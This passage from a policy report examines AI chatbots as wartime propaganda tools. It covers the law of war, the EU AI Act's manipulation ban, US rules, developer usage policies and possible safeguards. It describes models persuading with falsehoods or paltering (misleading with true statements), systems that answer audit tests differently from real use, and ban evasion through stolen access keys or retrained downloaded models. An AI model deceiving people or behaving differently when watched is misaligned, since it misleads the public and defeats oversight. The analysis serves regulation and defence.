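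A **false evacuation notice** is harder to judge because its legality depends on its purpose and likely effects. An army may not send one mainly to terrorise residents, or direct civilians onto a road to shield its own convoy from attack. Sending the notice in the UN's name with the UN emblem breaks another rule. The army might argue that it only wanted the enemy commander to expect an attack from the wrong direction, which would make the notice a ruse. But a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule, and the Red Cross advisers think false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if their purpose is to displace people.

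*Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* proposes a clearer rule prohibiting information operations that target civilians and threaten their survival. The rule would cover lies that prevent people from making informed decisions about staying alive, but not lies that cause only stress or inconvenience. Britain's broadcasts of April 1945, which sent German civilians to supposedly safe zones, would be a test case. If a chatbot gave a false notice like this, investigators would also have to find out who received it.

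The third case is a **hidden persona that argues against a war**. The law of war generally allows this, even though the operator is lying about who is speaking. A soldier who poses as a civilian online is pretending to have protected status, but this is perfidy only if he uses the pretence to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Article 20 doesn't apply, because it prohibits propaganda *for* war. The country where the audience lives may still prohibit the persona under its own laws.

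### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems that the law of war would allow. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
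3. The techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting "false or misleading information", so paltering, or misleading people with true statements, could count. But the third and fourth conditions exclude a lot of political persuasion. A chatbot that tricks a family into taking a mined road would probably meet them, but one that makes a German voter slightly less willing to support military aid probably wouldn't, because it doesn't lead to a decision that causes clear harm. Unintentional errors are mostly excluded too, since a system that "incidentally" gives false information may not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has warned users and added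 safeguards.

The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. From 2 August 2026, chatbots must also tell users that they are AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). From the same date, the Commission's AI Office can enforce a separate duty on providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of harmful manipulation. Neither rule requires a chatbot to name the government behind it.

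The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. One of its recitals, which explain how to read the Act, extends this exclusion to civilian systems used for those purposes, as reproduced by DATUREX GmbH (2024). An army could therefore use an ordinary commercial chatbot for propaganda without breaking the Act. The reproduced text does not limit the exclusion to European armies, so a foreign military targeting Europeans might claim it too.

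Commercial propagandists are in a weaker position. The French advertising agency whose fake news sites covered the fighting in Congo would have trouble showing that its purpose was exclusively military. Even if it failed to show this, a regulator would have to prove that the articles led readers into harmful decisions, which would be difficult because most of the articles drew little visible response.

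### US rules on messages to foreigners

American law mainly controls where the military directs its propaganda. Section 2241a of Title 10 of the US Code prohibits the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it. Section 1631 of the defence act for 2020 affirms that the military may conduct operations, including clandestine ones, in the "information environment" abroad. Neither section requires the messages to be true.

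Biddle notes that the internet makes it hard to keep propaganda aimed at foreigners away from Americans. A chatbot makes this harder still, because a broadcaster can target an audience by choosing a language and a transmitter, but someone who writes to a chatbot in Persian may be in Tehran or Los Angeles, and people in Iran may use software that hides their location.

### Company policies and models that anyone can download

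AI companies' terms can prohibit propaganda that the law allows. The four leading American developers took different approaches in terms they published between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Company | Influence operations | Government and national security use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans influence operations on behalf of states | Allows exceptions for selected agencies, such as for foreign intelligence analysis, but keeps the ban on disinformation campaigns |
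| OpenAI | Bans deceit, impersonation and election interference | Requires the company's approval for national security uses |
| Google | Bans impersonation and some misleading claims when the user means to deceive | Has no separate rule in its general policy on generative AI |
| xAI | Relies mostly on general duties to obey the law and avoid harm | Has no separate rule in its general policy |

On this wording, Anthropic's ban seems the most likely to cover an openly labelled government chatbot that tells the truth, because it depends partly on who the customer is, while Google's depends on whether the content deceives. But a government contract can replace these general terms. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded each of the four companies a contract worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 it pressed suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Since most propaganda aimed at foreigners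 is lawful, a contract allowing any lawful use could remove a company's ban on it.

AI companies enforce their terms by monitoring how customers use their models and closing the accounts of those who break them. Anthropic also shares information with authorities and other companies, which makes it harder for a banned operator to start again elsewhere. But a propagandist could get around a ban by using someone else's access. In one hacking case, an attacker stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks.

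Account bans can't stop people who run a downloaded model, because the developer can't see how they use it and has no account to close. They can copy and share the model, retrain it to refuse less and tune it to persuade. The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, but a regulator would still have to find the operator to enforce the ban.

Social media companies can act against a propaganda operator no matter which model wrote the posts, because the operator needs accounts on their platforms to reach people. They have much less power over a chatbot on the operator's own website.

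### Could safeguards favour truthful systems?

The four measures below could help a government or company that wants its system to be honest, or wants others to be able to check that it is. They would do little to stop an operator who wants to lie and works in secret.

**Truth-only instructions** can stop a model from inventing evidence when it has been told to win an argument. In the conspiracy experiments, such an instruction greatly reduced GPT-4o's success with false theories, but the model still paltered, misleading people with true statements. A stricter instruction could require the model to mention the strongest fact against its case. The army's chatbot in the earlier example would then have to disclose that the army had kept investigators away from the bread queue, unless the operator had kept that fact out of its sources. Where the facts are in dispute, the model can only repeat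 what its sources support, even if the operator sincerely wants it to tell the truth.

**Accuracy tests during post-training** would show a developer whether making a model more persuasive has also made it less accurate, as happened with GPT-4o. A high pass mark can still allow a lot of errors. If 96% of a model's claims are accurate and errors are independent, a conversation with 25 claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.96²⁵) of including at least one false claim. Claim-by-claim tests also miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. To catch it, testers could ask people after a conversation what they believe happened and compare their answers with the evidence.

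That comparison needs an agreed answer, which is often missing early in a war. Testers can still check for bias by giving the model identical evidence about two strikes, with only the names of the countries swapped. If the model describes one strike as an atrocity and the other as unproven, it is biased, whatever really happened.

**Disclosing the sponsor** would end the use of false identities wherever operators complied, and would let listeners hold a government to its record. Operators have a reason to avoid disclosure, because it would probably make the chatbot less persuasive to the sponsor's opponents. A named source could still palter, or mislead people with true statements, though disclosure would give people a reason to look for this. Disclosure would not settle disputed facts, but it would show people whose version they are hearing.

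**Independent audits** could catch an operator who gives journalists and villagers different answers or secretly changes the model's instructions. Auditors who read whole conversations could also spot some attempts to mislead with true statements, but they would need to know what the government knew to recognise a misleading omission. An army is unlikely to show them its classified targeting records, and without those they may be no better able than anyone else to tell who fired a missile.

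Audits could also endanger people in an enemy country who use the chatbot, because its records could identify them to their own security services. Auditors could avoid this by holding test conversations instead of reading real ones, but the operator might recognise the tests and answer them more carefully. A safer compromise might be to delete names and locations before auditors see the records, though what people write about their own lives can still identify them.

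### Should democracies openly persuade foreign publics?

One argument for labelled chatbots is that their audience has a right to receive information across borders. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right and lets governments restrict it only under specific conditions, so a government that blocks foreign news has to justify doing so. When the EU suspended RT, free-expression experts from the UN and regional bodies argued that access to information counters propaganda better than censorship does. A labelled chatbot would provide such access and let people argue back. Without it, many would hear only their own government. If it helps soldiers surrender safely, it may also save lives on both sides.

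Opponents can reply that a government at war is a poor judge of which truths foreigners need. The European Commission describes ethical persuasion as serving both parties' interests, but a state that wants its enemy to lose may care little about what happens to the people it persuades. Those people can't vote out the government persuading them or demand its records, and their own government may punish them for using the chatbot.

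Supporters can answer that the label lets people discount what they hear and decide whether to take part. This is a fair reply to the charge of manipulation, but a label does little to protect someone who could go to prison for opening the chat. Democracies may also dislike the principle this reply commits them to. If a labelled American chatbot is acceptable in Iran, it is hard to object to a labelled Iranian one in America just because it is foreign. The EU's ban on RT, an openly Russian broadcaster, is already hard to reconcile with that principle.

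The case for open persuasion is strongest when people need practical information they can soon check, such as how to surrender or which crossing is open. It is weaker when the aim is to change their view of the whole war, because the sponsor then has the most freedom to choose which facts to present.

A truth-only rule would be hardest to follow when the truth hurt the government sponsoring the chatbot. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, an American chatbot under this rule would have had to tell Iranians that the evidence pointed to a US missile, even though Washington had not accepted blame. A government that would not allow that answer should not call its chatbot truthful.
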